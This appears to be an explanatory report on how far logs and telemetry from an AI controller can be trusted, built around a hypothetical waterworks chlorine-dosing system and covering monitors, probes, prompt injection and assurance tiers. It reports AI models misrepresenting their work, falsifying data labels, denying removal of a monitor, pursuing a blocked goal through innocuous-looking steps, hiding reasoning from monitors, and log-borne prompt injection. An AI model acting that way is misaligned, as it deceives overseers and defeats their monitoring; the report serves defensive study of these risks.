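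Restricting the controller makes sense when staff doubt the telemetry but don't know which part is false. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* describes a ladder of autonomy for AI agents that manage networks. On the lowest rung an agent may only read data, higher up it may propose changes, and at the top it makes changes and checks the results itself. Each rung requires its own evidence and independent checks. The survey uses the ladder to decide how much authority to give an agent initially, but a plant could also use it to reduce that authority later. If the evidence for the top rung failed, the waterworks' AI would only propose doses, and a simple fixed rule would run the pumps.

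The fixed rule must not use the reading that is in doubt. The usual rule of 1.2 grams per cubic metre needs a flow reading, so it gives the wrong dose when that reading is false. A constant 480 grams an hour is cruder but doesn't need the flow meters. If engineers know from the size of the river pumps that the true flow is between 300 and 450 cubic metres an hour, the dose will be between about 1.07 and 1.6 milligrams per litre. They can decide in advance whether that range is acceptable and for how long.

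Handing over to a person works only if that person has more reliable information than the AI. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. An engineer woken at 02:20 who sees the same false readings the AI received will probably make the same mistake. The engineer needs a test kit for the water, a pump control that bypasses the AI, and permission to use it without calling a manager first.

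A safe stop at the waterworks means closing the outlet to the town as well as stopping the pumps. If the storage tank downstream holds 2,000 cubic metres of treated water and the town uses 400 an hour, customers have five hours of water left. After that, hospitals and firefighters lose their supply too. Stopping is a good response to a suspected tenfold overdose, but staff have to use the five hours to find the fault or arrange another supply.

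The plant should also consider what an intruder could gain from its automatic response. If the plant shuts down whenever telemetry disappears, an intruder can cut off the town's water by cutting one cable. If it carries on as normal, an intruder can cut the same cable to hide an attack on the dose. Switching to a fixed dose that is safe for several hours leaves an intruder less to gain than either response, and gives a technician time to reach the pump house and test the water by hand.

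## Does an authentic record tell the truth about what the model is doing?

At 03:20 the waterworks' AI controller cuts the chlorine dose from 480 grams an hour to 430 and records the reason as "chlorine demand is falling". The recorder signs the entry, the regulator's next checkpoint covers it, and a receipt from the pump drive confirms the new rate. If the controller actually made the cut because its prompt mentions a monthly chlorine budget, the recorded explanation is false even though every link of the telemetry path worked.

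Relying parties can partly allow for this by considering how much the model influences each source of telemetry. The table starts with the source the model controls most.

| Source | How the model shapes it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and stated reasons | It chooses every word | What the model reported | Whether the report is true |
| Written reasoning | It chooses the words, but may need them to solve a hard problem | Plans and motives that the model wrote down | Anything it left unwritten |
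| Tool requests | It chooses them, but only a real request has an effect | What the model tried to do | Why, or what happened next |
| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text | They are a by-product of its work, though training can change them | Patterns that often accompany deception | A reliable verdict on a single case |
| Effects measured outside the model | Only by acting | What happened to the water | The motive |

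### Summaries and stated reasons

A model can write the same summary whatever it has done, as when an OpenAI agent denied removing its monitor in October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, includes tests of whether models report their work honestly. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into false reports, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions its products include to discourage such behaviour, so neither model's rate applies to ordinary use.

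The card also includes results from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction, so asking a model to confirm its own report is a weak check.

The low rate does little to reassure Apollo. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples, and a model that treats a task as a possible test may behave differently in ordinary work. An accurate record of good behaviour in a test can therefore mislead a buyer.

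### Chain of thought as telemetry

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text like any other log. The controller's reasoning at 03:20 might mention the chlorine budget even though its stated reason does not. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can infer what a model did from such records. It reports that Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability is substantially lower than that of earlier models.

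OpenAI first tested Astra without encouraging it to hide anything. Astra carried out a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or the full record. OpenAI scored the monitor on both the cases it caught and the innocent cases it cleared.

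When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally did worse when it saw the full record. It did better when it saw only the actions, but OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to flaws in the tests. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two tests. In those tests, something in the task had influenced Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a plausible, independent justification. "Chlorine demand is falling" would be a justification of this kind.

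Further tests measured how well Astra could control or hide its reasoning when instructed to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran two of the tests below.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a rule about how to write its reasoning, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Followed such a rule in AISI's test | 93% | 48% |
| Difficulty of contest maths problems solved half the time without written reasoning, as a time horizon (AISI) | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
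| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, when the model had instructions to avoid detection | Under 11% | Nearly 100% |
| Secretly solved a maths problem that needs written reasoning, without the full-record monitor noticing | Never | Never |

In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer, though a monitor with the full record still caught them all.

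OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. AISI says its maths figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and makes no claim about its overall monitorability.

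These caveats matter, but the limit that reassures OpenAI is rising. If the maths figures are roughly right, the problems that the newer model can solve without writing anything down are more than eight times as long as the older model's. OpenAI also concedes that it probably could not reliably catch deliberate underperformance. It is still investigating why Astra has more control over its reasoning, and is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the reasoning text.

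### Whether to keep reading the reasoning

The best argument for keeping the model's reasoning as a signal is that some misbehaviour leaves little other evidence. A dose that is 5% too low looks the same at the pump whether the error was accidental or deliberate. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

A model's written reasoning may look clean only because the model left something out, which is an argument against relying on it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, reports that in a small share of training episodes, the model's internal activations indicated reasoning about how its work would be graded, but this reasoning never appeared in the text.

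The two sides disagree most about tasks that are too hard to do without written reasoning. If a model has to write down a harmful plan to carry it out, the plan is there for a monitor to find. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can still fail in such cases. Measurements of how well models control their reasoning are also unsettled. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) identifies limitations in current tests, although its experiments do not establish that any model deliberately evades a monitor.

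The waterworks should therefore record the reasoning and treat any mention of the chlorine budget as a good reason to investigate, but it should run its other checks even when the reasoning doesn't mention the budget. Incriminating text still needs investigation, because OpenAI's monitor sometimes flagged Sol for shortcuts that Sol had considered or tried and then reversed.

The record also has to include the model's reasoning. Some providers give customers only a summary of it, and AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. The log should mark each missing summary as a gap.

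### Tool requests and their sequence

A controller can't change the dose without sending a command, so its tool requests are harder to falsify than its explanations. OpenAI finds that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag them without seeing the model's reasoning. Subtler actions, such as setting a slightly low dose, are harder to judge.

A monitor that checks one request at a time can also miss a problem that is visible only across several requests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that pursued a blocked goal through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions,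 and staff judged the missed actions to be of low severity.

At the waterworks, a rule that allows any change of up to 5% would allow 15 successive 5% increases, which together would more than double the dose. The monitor also needs a limit on the total change over an hour or a day.

### Activation monitors

OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results to get a score, and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. The waterworks can use a probe only if it runs the model itself or the provider gives it access to the activations.

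Researchers often summarise a probe's quality as its AUROC, the chance that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But a probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the low false alarm rates that a control room needs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The controller makes 1,440 decisions a day, so at those rates the control room would get about 29 or 14 false alarms a day. The probe also read the activations of a second model processing the transcripts, not those of the agent that produced them.

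*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found a starker gap in a test of agents that read hostile instructions in their tools' results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases in which an agent followed the instructions. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the test had fewer than the 40 positive cases required in advance, but it is still a reason not to choose a monitor by its AUROC.

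Repeated decisions make false alarms more likely. If each of n decisions has a false alarm probability p and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, a control room that receives one decision a minute has a 45% chance of a false alarm in any hour.

Gao also calculates how many safe examples are necessary to set a threshold. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the false alarm rate is no more than α, the tester needs at least

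m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

independent examples. For a 5% rate with 95% confidence, m is 59, and for a 1% rate it is 299. Five hours of minute-by-minute entries from one quiet night would supply 300 examples, but they would be too alike to count as independent.

A threshold can also stop working when the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested fixed probes for harmful prompts on updated versions of the underlying models. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in their main tests, so checking it would have revealed almost nothing. At the waterworks, the same rise would mean about 218 false alarms a day instead of about 15.

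Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of the study's first phase, without new labelling. Those prompts need to be protected like a signing key, because when Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of them, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The waterworks should therefore test its probe on labelled harmful examples as well as harmless ones after every model update.

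Probes can also pick up the wrong pattern. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that they often confuse lying with negation, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that some "deception" probes are trained only on whether a statement is a lie. But a controller can deceive with true statements, for example by reporting a normal flow and leaving out a low chlorine reading. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, and a controller that runs for months may produce both.

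The most encouraging results come from models that researchers trained to have hidden goals. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes identified false denials of those goals with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models. In one set-up, however, at a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of false denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to users of the free version.

Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so anyone with the model and the complete input could work out everything the activations contain. They therefore don't reveal a separate set of hidden intentions. A probe may still find a pattern that a person reading the text would miss. Probes are useful for choosing which of the controller's decisions to review, but on current evidence a probe's result alone is not enough to clear one.

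### Testing a reason against the water

Measurements outside the model can test some of its explanations. At a flow of 400 cubic metres an hour, cutting the dose by 50 grams an hour removes 0.125 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The level at the outlet should then fall from 0.5 to about 0.375 milligrams per litre if chlorine demand has not changed, but stay near 0.5 if demand has fallen enough to justify the cut.

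A fall to 0.375 would contradict the controller's stated reason, regardless of what its reasoning or activations contained. A steady level would support the claim about the water, but the controller might still have made the cut because of the budget. The level matters more than the motive to the people drinking the water, but the motive matters to the regulator because a controller that puts the budget first may make the same cut again when demand has not fallen.

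### When an AI model reads the log

Few people have time to read 1,440 entries a day, so the waterworks may have a second AI model read the log and report anything unusual. That model is then part of the telemetry path, and its mistakes affect the control room the same way a faulty screen would.

Monitors can make mistakes even when no attacker is involved. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that an OpenAI classifier caught 20 of 21 clear cases of serious misbehaviour by that earlier model, but only 69% of a larger set of 63 borderline cases. With Astra, a monitor designed for one sabotage test caught almost everything when it had the full record. OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give the same kind of sabotage the top priority that pages its security team, even though the record contained the evidence.

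Text inside the log can also mislead the reader. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a design for AI systems that investigate intrusions, treats telemetry as partly written by the adversary, because outsiders choose some of the names and requests that a system records. A language model that reads those fields may follow them as instructions (prompt injection). Signing the log doesn't prevent this, as in the earlier case of planted cloud telemetry.

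How often this works depends heavily on the model. *LogJack* (2026) planted instructions in cloud logs and gave the logs to AI agents that debug software. The planted text took control in 86.2% of 160 runs with Llama 3.3 70B. It never took control with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it influenced 19.4% of that model's runs. Newer models are more resistant but not immune. For 1,810 attacks hidden in various kinds of content, OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% success rate within 15 attempts against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol.

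*LogJack* also found that some models treat ordinary operational text as instructions, even when nobody has planted anything in it. A technician at the waterworks might write "ignore low readings until noon" in a maintenance note while cleaning a sensor. If the reading model finds the note one morning a week later and applies it to the current readings, it could dismiss a real chlorine failure.

### Keeping untrusted text apart

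The main defence is to separate fields that the system measures from text that somebody else wrote. At the waterworks, the time, flow, chlorine level, pump rate and sender's account count as measured fields, provided that each comes from its own device. Technicians' notes count as written text, and so does the controller's stated reason, because a false explanation from one model can mislead another.

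He and Yu built this separation into their telemetry system. The AI reader receives typed values by default, such as a status code or a number, and must request free text separately. That text arrives inside markers that identify it as untrusted. In their tests, planted instructions hijacked the reader in 39 of 50 trials with plain text logs and 31 of 50 with a standard structured format, but in none of 50 with the separated version. In 48 of those 50, the reader diagnosed the fault without opening the free text.

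He and Yu tested their own system on models that are now old. No successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. They acknowledge that the markers are only a mitigation once the reader opens the text, because the model may still follow what it reads. The structured format had a 62% hijack rate, so putting text into named fields is not enough if the reader receives all the fields.

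Filtering the text for suspicious phrases is less dependable. *LogJack* found that such scanning fails because planted text blends in with normal log formatting, while checking the reader's proposed commands partly works. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) includes a stricter control that limits the reader's output to fixed labels such as benign, suspicious or malicious. The reader can still give the wrong label, but it can't pass an attacker's sentence to the control room. The paper treats this and its other defences as baselines, not complete solutions.

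It also helps to limit what the AI reader can do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* finds that the evidence for AI in operations is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis but much less complete for making changes. The waterworks' AI reader should have no access to the pumps or the alarm settings. The low-chlorine telephone alarm should keep running on the sensor's numbers alone, so that the AI reader can raise additional alarms but can't cancel that one.

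## What do assurance tiers certify, and how is one chosen?

The waterworks' regulator cannot examine every sensor, key and seal each time it reads a log, so it would like a grade that sums up how far to rely on the record. An assurance tier is such a grade, based on how much evidence supports a claim and which faults or adversaries the claim holds against. Engineers have used such labels for decades, but "Level 3" on a data sheet could refer to how rarely a system fails, what kind of attacker it can resist, or how closely somebody examined it.

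### Levels for failures

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (Lundteigen, 2026), stresses that a SIL applies to one safety function, not to a whole system. At the waterworks, such a function could be a cut-out that closes the dosing valve when chlorine at the outlet exceeds 2 milligrams per litre.

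The plant needs this cut-out less than once a year, so its SIL limits the probability that it fails when needed. A cut-out that fails once in every 200 times it is needed is in the SIL 2 band, which covers failure probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the dosing controls let an overdose start once every two years, an overdose should get past the cut-out about once every 400 years.

For functions that work continuously or at least once a year, the SIL instead limits dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 covers rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and each higher level divides both limits by ten, so SIL 4 covers 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. At the upper limits, a SIL 1 function fails dangerously about once in 11 years and a SIL 4 function about once in 11,000 years.

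Lundteigen explains that engineers need SILs as well as failure rates because the rates exclude some kinds of failure, and a designer can't work out from them which circuits, programming methods or procedures to use. Each SIL therefore comes with tables of methods. For example, automated checks for error-prone code are highly recommended only from SIL 3 upwards. ABB, which makes industrial controllers, notes in a brochure that a function achieves a SIL only if its architecture, its failure rate and the methods used to design it all meet the standard.

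The methods matter most for software, which doesn't wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the established approach as applying stricter techniques at each higher SIL instead of measuring random failures. The failure rate attached to a software SIL is therefore closer to a target than a measurement. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) notes that some standards don't equate the levels with failure rates.

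ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D. Engineers choose one by asking how badly a failure could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. DO-178C grades aircraft software from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could destroy the aircraft. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares these scales by approximate failure rate. Aviation ranges from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion hours for the most critical, and the strictest level for cars is slightly less demanding than aviation's. The comparison is rough because a DO-178C level determines how much development and checking the software needs, not a measured failure rate.

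Experts disagree on whether the AI controller itself can have a SIL. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a SIL depends on the consequences of failure, so engineers can treat an AI system as a black box and work out its SIL in the usual way. It adds that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it, although an engineer who sees the same false readings as the AI is a weak safeguard.

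Working out which SIL a function needs is much easier than showing that an AI meets it. Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, as not permitting AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports a narrower rule, which recommends against AI at SIL 2 and above. One reason is that an AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, and nobody can review a trained model line by line. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) suggests some approaches, and Lundteigen says work on a formal standard is in progress. For now, the waterworks would do better to seek a SIL for the cut-out than for the AI controller.

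### Levels for attackers and for evaluation

IEC 62443, a family of standards for securing industrial control systems, grades equipment by the attacker it can resist. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated methods and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. The standards distinguish a plant's target level, the level its equipment is capable of and the level the plant achieves. For example, a controller capable of level 3 achieves much less if nobody changes its factory password.

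The Orange Book's classes run from D, for systems that fail to qualify for a higher class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Most steps add protection. For example, C2 adds audit records and B2 adds a trusted path. The step from B3 to A1 adds only formal evidence that the design is sound.

In Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced it, the vendor lists a product's security claims in one document. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, grades how thoroughly evaluators checked those claims rather than how strong the protection is. FIPS 140-3, a US standard for modules that hold cryptographic keys, ranges from level 1, with little physical protection, to level 4, where the module must erase its keys if it detects an attempt to open it.

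| Scale | Lowest to highest | What a higher level means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | SIL 1 to 4 | A safety function fails less often and its designers used stricter methods | Whether an intruder can defeat it |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A to D | A failure would be more dangerous, so designers have to do more to prevent it | Whether the car's crash log is complete |
| DO-178C | Level E to A | A software failure would do more harm, so the software needs more checking | Whether the programmers received the right requirements |
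| IEC 62443 | SL 1 to 4 | The equipment resists a more capable attacker | How often it fails with nobody attacking |
| Orange Book | D to A1 | The system has stronger access controls or better evidence for them | Whether the data entering it are true |
| Common Criteria | EAL 1 to 7 | Evaluators examined the product more thoroughly | Whether the buyer needs the claims they examined |
| FIPS 140-3 | Level 1 to 4 | The module protects its keys better | Whether it signs true readings |

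A high grade on one of these scales implies nothing about the others. The cut-out's failure rate of one in 200 assumes that failures happen by chance. An intruder who holds the chlorine reading at 0.5 defeats the cut-out every time, even though its SIL certificate remains valid. A pump controller that resists skilled attackers may still break down every month.

Even within one scale, the meaning of a grade depends on what the evaluators set out to check. Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. A thorough evaluation can also miss a flaw. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University found that some Infineon security chips, including TPMs, generated keys so weak that an attacker could compute the private key from the public one. Some of the affected products had been certified at EAL5 or under FIPS 140-2. A verifier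 that trusted a signing key from such a TPM would have accepted forged quotes.

### Proposals for AI systems

Three recent proposals grade AI systems more directly, but they too measure different things.

*Auditable Agents* grades the protection of an AI agent's log. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 is an append-only log, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that an outside party can check. The scale is easy to apply, but it ranks mechanisms regardless of who controls them. An append-only log on a machine the agent can't reach is only level 1, but it is safer than a level 2 log on the agent's own disk, where the agent could recompute the whole chain. A log can also reach level 3 while the operator holds the signing key. For an audit, *Auditable Agents* also sets separate minimums for other properties, including the share of actions that the log covers, so strong signatures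 can't make up for missing entries.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* grades claims about the trustworthiness of AI systems that act in the physical world on a scale from T0 to T5. At T0, there is no substantiated claim. At T1, the system performs narrow, predefined tasks within physical limits and under constant supervision. At T3, it is responsible for a complete task under validated conditions, and at T4, it can also handle a defined set of failures without immediate human help. At T5, the operator keeps the claim justified as the system changes. Each grade applies to a particular system, task and environment, so one robot can have several grades. The survey describes the scale as analytical, not a certification scheme, and leaves numerical thresholds to each industry.

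*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models.

| Level | Auditors' access | What they can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with the system and limited internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
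| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records, log samples and staff interviews | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

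An AAL indicates how confident auditors are in their findings, not how safe the company is. Auditors could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the two higher levels infeasible for now, but say that AAL-3 might become practical in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment begins soon. They also acknowledge that AAL already stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, which grades how securely people log in, so "AAL-2" is ambiguous without its full name.

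No adopted standard appears to grade AI telemetry. The four AR4SI tiers come closest, but they are still a draft and describe one machine's attestation result, not the path from a sensor to a control room. Zhao reviewed current drafts from NIST, the IETF and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and found that they describe what a system should record or enable, not which records would settle a particular claim. One IETF draft requires an agent's audit records to be tamper-evident, but the requirement is pass-or-fail.

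### An illustrative scale for telemetry

The following scale is illustrative and has no official standing. It grades a telemetry path by who could falsify it unnoticed, meaning without the relying party finding out before making its decision. Falsifying here includes adding, changing or omitting entries and feeding in false readings.

| Tier | Who could falsify the path unnoticed | Evidence needed | A claim this permits |
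|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system | None beyond the AI system's own log | "The AI system reported a dose of 480 grams an hour" |
| 1 | An administrator, but not the AI system | A recorder and signing key beyond the AI's reach | "The AI system did not falsify this record" |
| 2 | An operator with physical access, but not an administrator working remotely | An attested recorder with current firmware, and checkpoints in outside hands | "Nobody falsified this record over the network" |
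| 3 | Only the hardware maker, or a state that can compel it | The evidence for tier 2, plus sealed machines, registered processors and outside inspections | "The company did not falsify this record" |

An intruder or AI system that obtains an administrator's password counts as an administrator. The order isn't perfect, because a hardware maker who wanted to falsify the waterworks' log might need help from someone at the plant. The scale also doesn't cover accidents, such as a film on the chlorine sensor, which can make a tier 3 record false.

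The claims need careful wording too. Signatures and an outside checkpoint show only whether somebody altered the recorded entries. They support neither part of the common claim, which Zhao discusses, that an operator's logs are "complete and tamper-proof".

### Grading the waterworks

Suppose the regulator has sealed and inspected the AI controller's server, as before, but nothing else in the plant. The links might then have these grades.

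| Link | Arrangement | Who could falsify it unnoticed | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor | Technicians calibrate it at the device | An operator with physical access | 2 |
| Local controller | It signs the sensor's readings, but engineers can reprogram it over the network | An administrator | 1 |
| AI controller's server | Sealed and attested, with the recorder beyond the AI's reach | Only the hardware maker | 3 |
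| Pump drive | It signs a numbered receipt for every command and accepts new software only at its own panel | An operator with physical access | 2 |
| Network and historian | They carry and store signed entries, and the regulator holds hourly checkpoints | Nobody without a device's signing key | 3 |
| Control room screen | The AI controller writes the status line | The AI system | 0 |
| Telephone alarm | An administrator can change its threshold | An administrator | 1 |

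A claim depends on some of these links and not others. If it depends on n links with grades g₁ to gₙ, its own grade can be no higher than

g = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

because anyone who can falsify one necessary link can falsify the conclusion. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* has a similar rule, under which a system's level cannot exceed its least adequately supported safety-critical dimension.

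| Claim | Links it depends on | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Chlorine is normal", from the status line | Sensor, local controller, network and historian, screen | 0 |
| "Chlorine stayed above 0.2 all night", checked by the regulator with its own software | Sensor, local controller, network and historian | 1 |
| "The pump accepted no command above 600 grams an hour" | Pump drive, network and historian | 2 |
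| "The server had loaded the audited model" | AI controller's server, network and historian | 3 |

Sealing the server, the most expensive protection, therefore does nothing for the control room, where staff still rely on a line of text that the AI controller writes. The plant could raise the claim from tier 0 to tier 1 by displaying the signed sensor reading on a screen the AI can't draw on. To raise both chlorine claims to tier 2, it would also have to stop engineers from reprogramming the local controller remotely.

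For random failures, a safety function can have a lower SIL than any of its components. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*, a page from a product manual, explains that engineers add the hourly failure rates of every component in the function. If a sensor, a controller and a valve have rates of 4, 3 and 5 × 10⁻⁷, each is in the SIL 2 band, but their total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ is in the lower SIL 1 band.

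Independent records can together provide stronger assurance than any one of them alone. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) describes integrity-level decomposition, in which designers divide a function between redundant parts that may each need a lower level than the whole. Under ISO 26262, for example, two sufficiently independent ASIL B parts can together meet ASIL D. The regulator could similarly install its own sealed chlorine sensor at the outlet, with a separate power supply and mobile connection. If an administrator then falsified the company's reading, the regulator could see that the two readings disagreed. If the regulator's sensor is at tier 3, only someone able to falsify a tier 3 path could hide the deception. Two sensors under the same administrator would not raise the tier.

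### Choosing a tier

The right tier depends on who could gain from a false record and has the means to produce one. The control room needs tier 2 for the chlorine reading, to guard against tampering by the AI system or intruders on the network. The regulator also has to guard against tampering by the company, so it should ask for tier 3 when it investigates an overdose. A clerk who uses the log to order next month's chlorine can manage with tier 0, because checks against the delivery notes and the tank will soon expose a large error.

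How much assurance work is worthwhile depends on the possible harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that less confidence and less assurance work can be justified for lower-risk systems, while the most critical may always need the maximum. It notes that no standard defines how much confidence or work is enough for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves. Brundage and colleagues also consider incentives, and suggest higher assurance levels where a company has strong reasons to cut corners.

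However, potential harm alone is a poor basis for choosing a tier. A false chlorine reading could poison a town whether it comes from sabotage or a film on the sensor, but a tamper seal only helps against sabotage. If the sensor has fouled four times this year and has never been attacked, the plant should first buy a second sensor of a different type, even though this may not change the tier.

### False precision

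A grade can look more exact than the evidence behind it. Engineers need about 3/λ hours of realistic operation without a dangerous failure to show through testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system has no more than λ such failures an hour. That is 300,000 hours, or 34 years, for the upper limit of SIL 1, and 34,000 years for that of SIL 4. A model update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

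With ordinary software, engineers rely on the methods in the tables instead. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers adding tables of methods for AI, which should be as effective at each SIL as the existing methods. But it points out that safety standards don't define how to measure effectiveness, so it is unclear how anyone would compare the two sets.

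In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that AI can earn very high confidence, because nobody can understand its internal workings well enough. They would instead rely on conventional components that guard the AI, such as the waterworks' cut-out. This seems the better approach for any function that needs a high SIL.

The illustrative tiers do not use failure rates, but assigning them still requires judgment. For example, an assessor who puts the server at tier 3 assumes that its firmware has no flaw an administrator could exploit. The assessor should publish each link's grade and the reasons for it so that others can challenge them. Nobody should average the grades, because the average for the seven links at the waterworks, 1.7, does not describe any of the four claims.

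### Certificates and model updates

A certificate describes a system as it was when assessed. Lundteigen gives five years as an example interval between safety assessments of a working plant, but a company may update an AI model several times a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because a new tool or a looser filter can matter as much as a new model. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

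Attestation can automate part of this, because the regulator can suspend the affected grade as soon as a quote stops matching the hashes listed in the certificate.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends working out which claims and tests a change affects, with targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for major ones. This avoids the waste of cancelling every grade after every change. New model weights, for example, would suspend the claim that the server had loaded the audited model, but not the claim about pump commands, because the pump drive records those whichever model is running. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also favour continuous, incremental assurance, and they want to support it with a more rigorous argument from the evidence to each claim. An assessor could use that argument to trace which conclusions depend on the part that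 changed.

A grade can also fall even when nothing at the plant has changed. If researchers publish a firmware flaw that lets an administrator forge attestation, an affected server drops to tier 1 that day. Certificates therefore need an expiry date, and someone has to watch for new attacks in the meantime.

### Box-ticking

A company that needs tier 2 for a licence will look for the cheapest arrangement that qualifies. It might send the regulator hourly checkpoints knowing that nobody compares them with the log. Assessors can miss this if they mainly read documents. Lundteigen describes typical safety assessments as spot checks of the main documents plus one or two days of visits and interviews. Brundage and colleagues list the risk that AI auditing becomes a "checkbox exercise" among their most urgent challenges, and propose a separate body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

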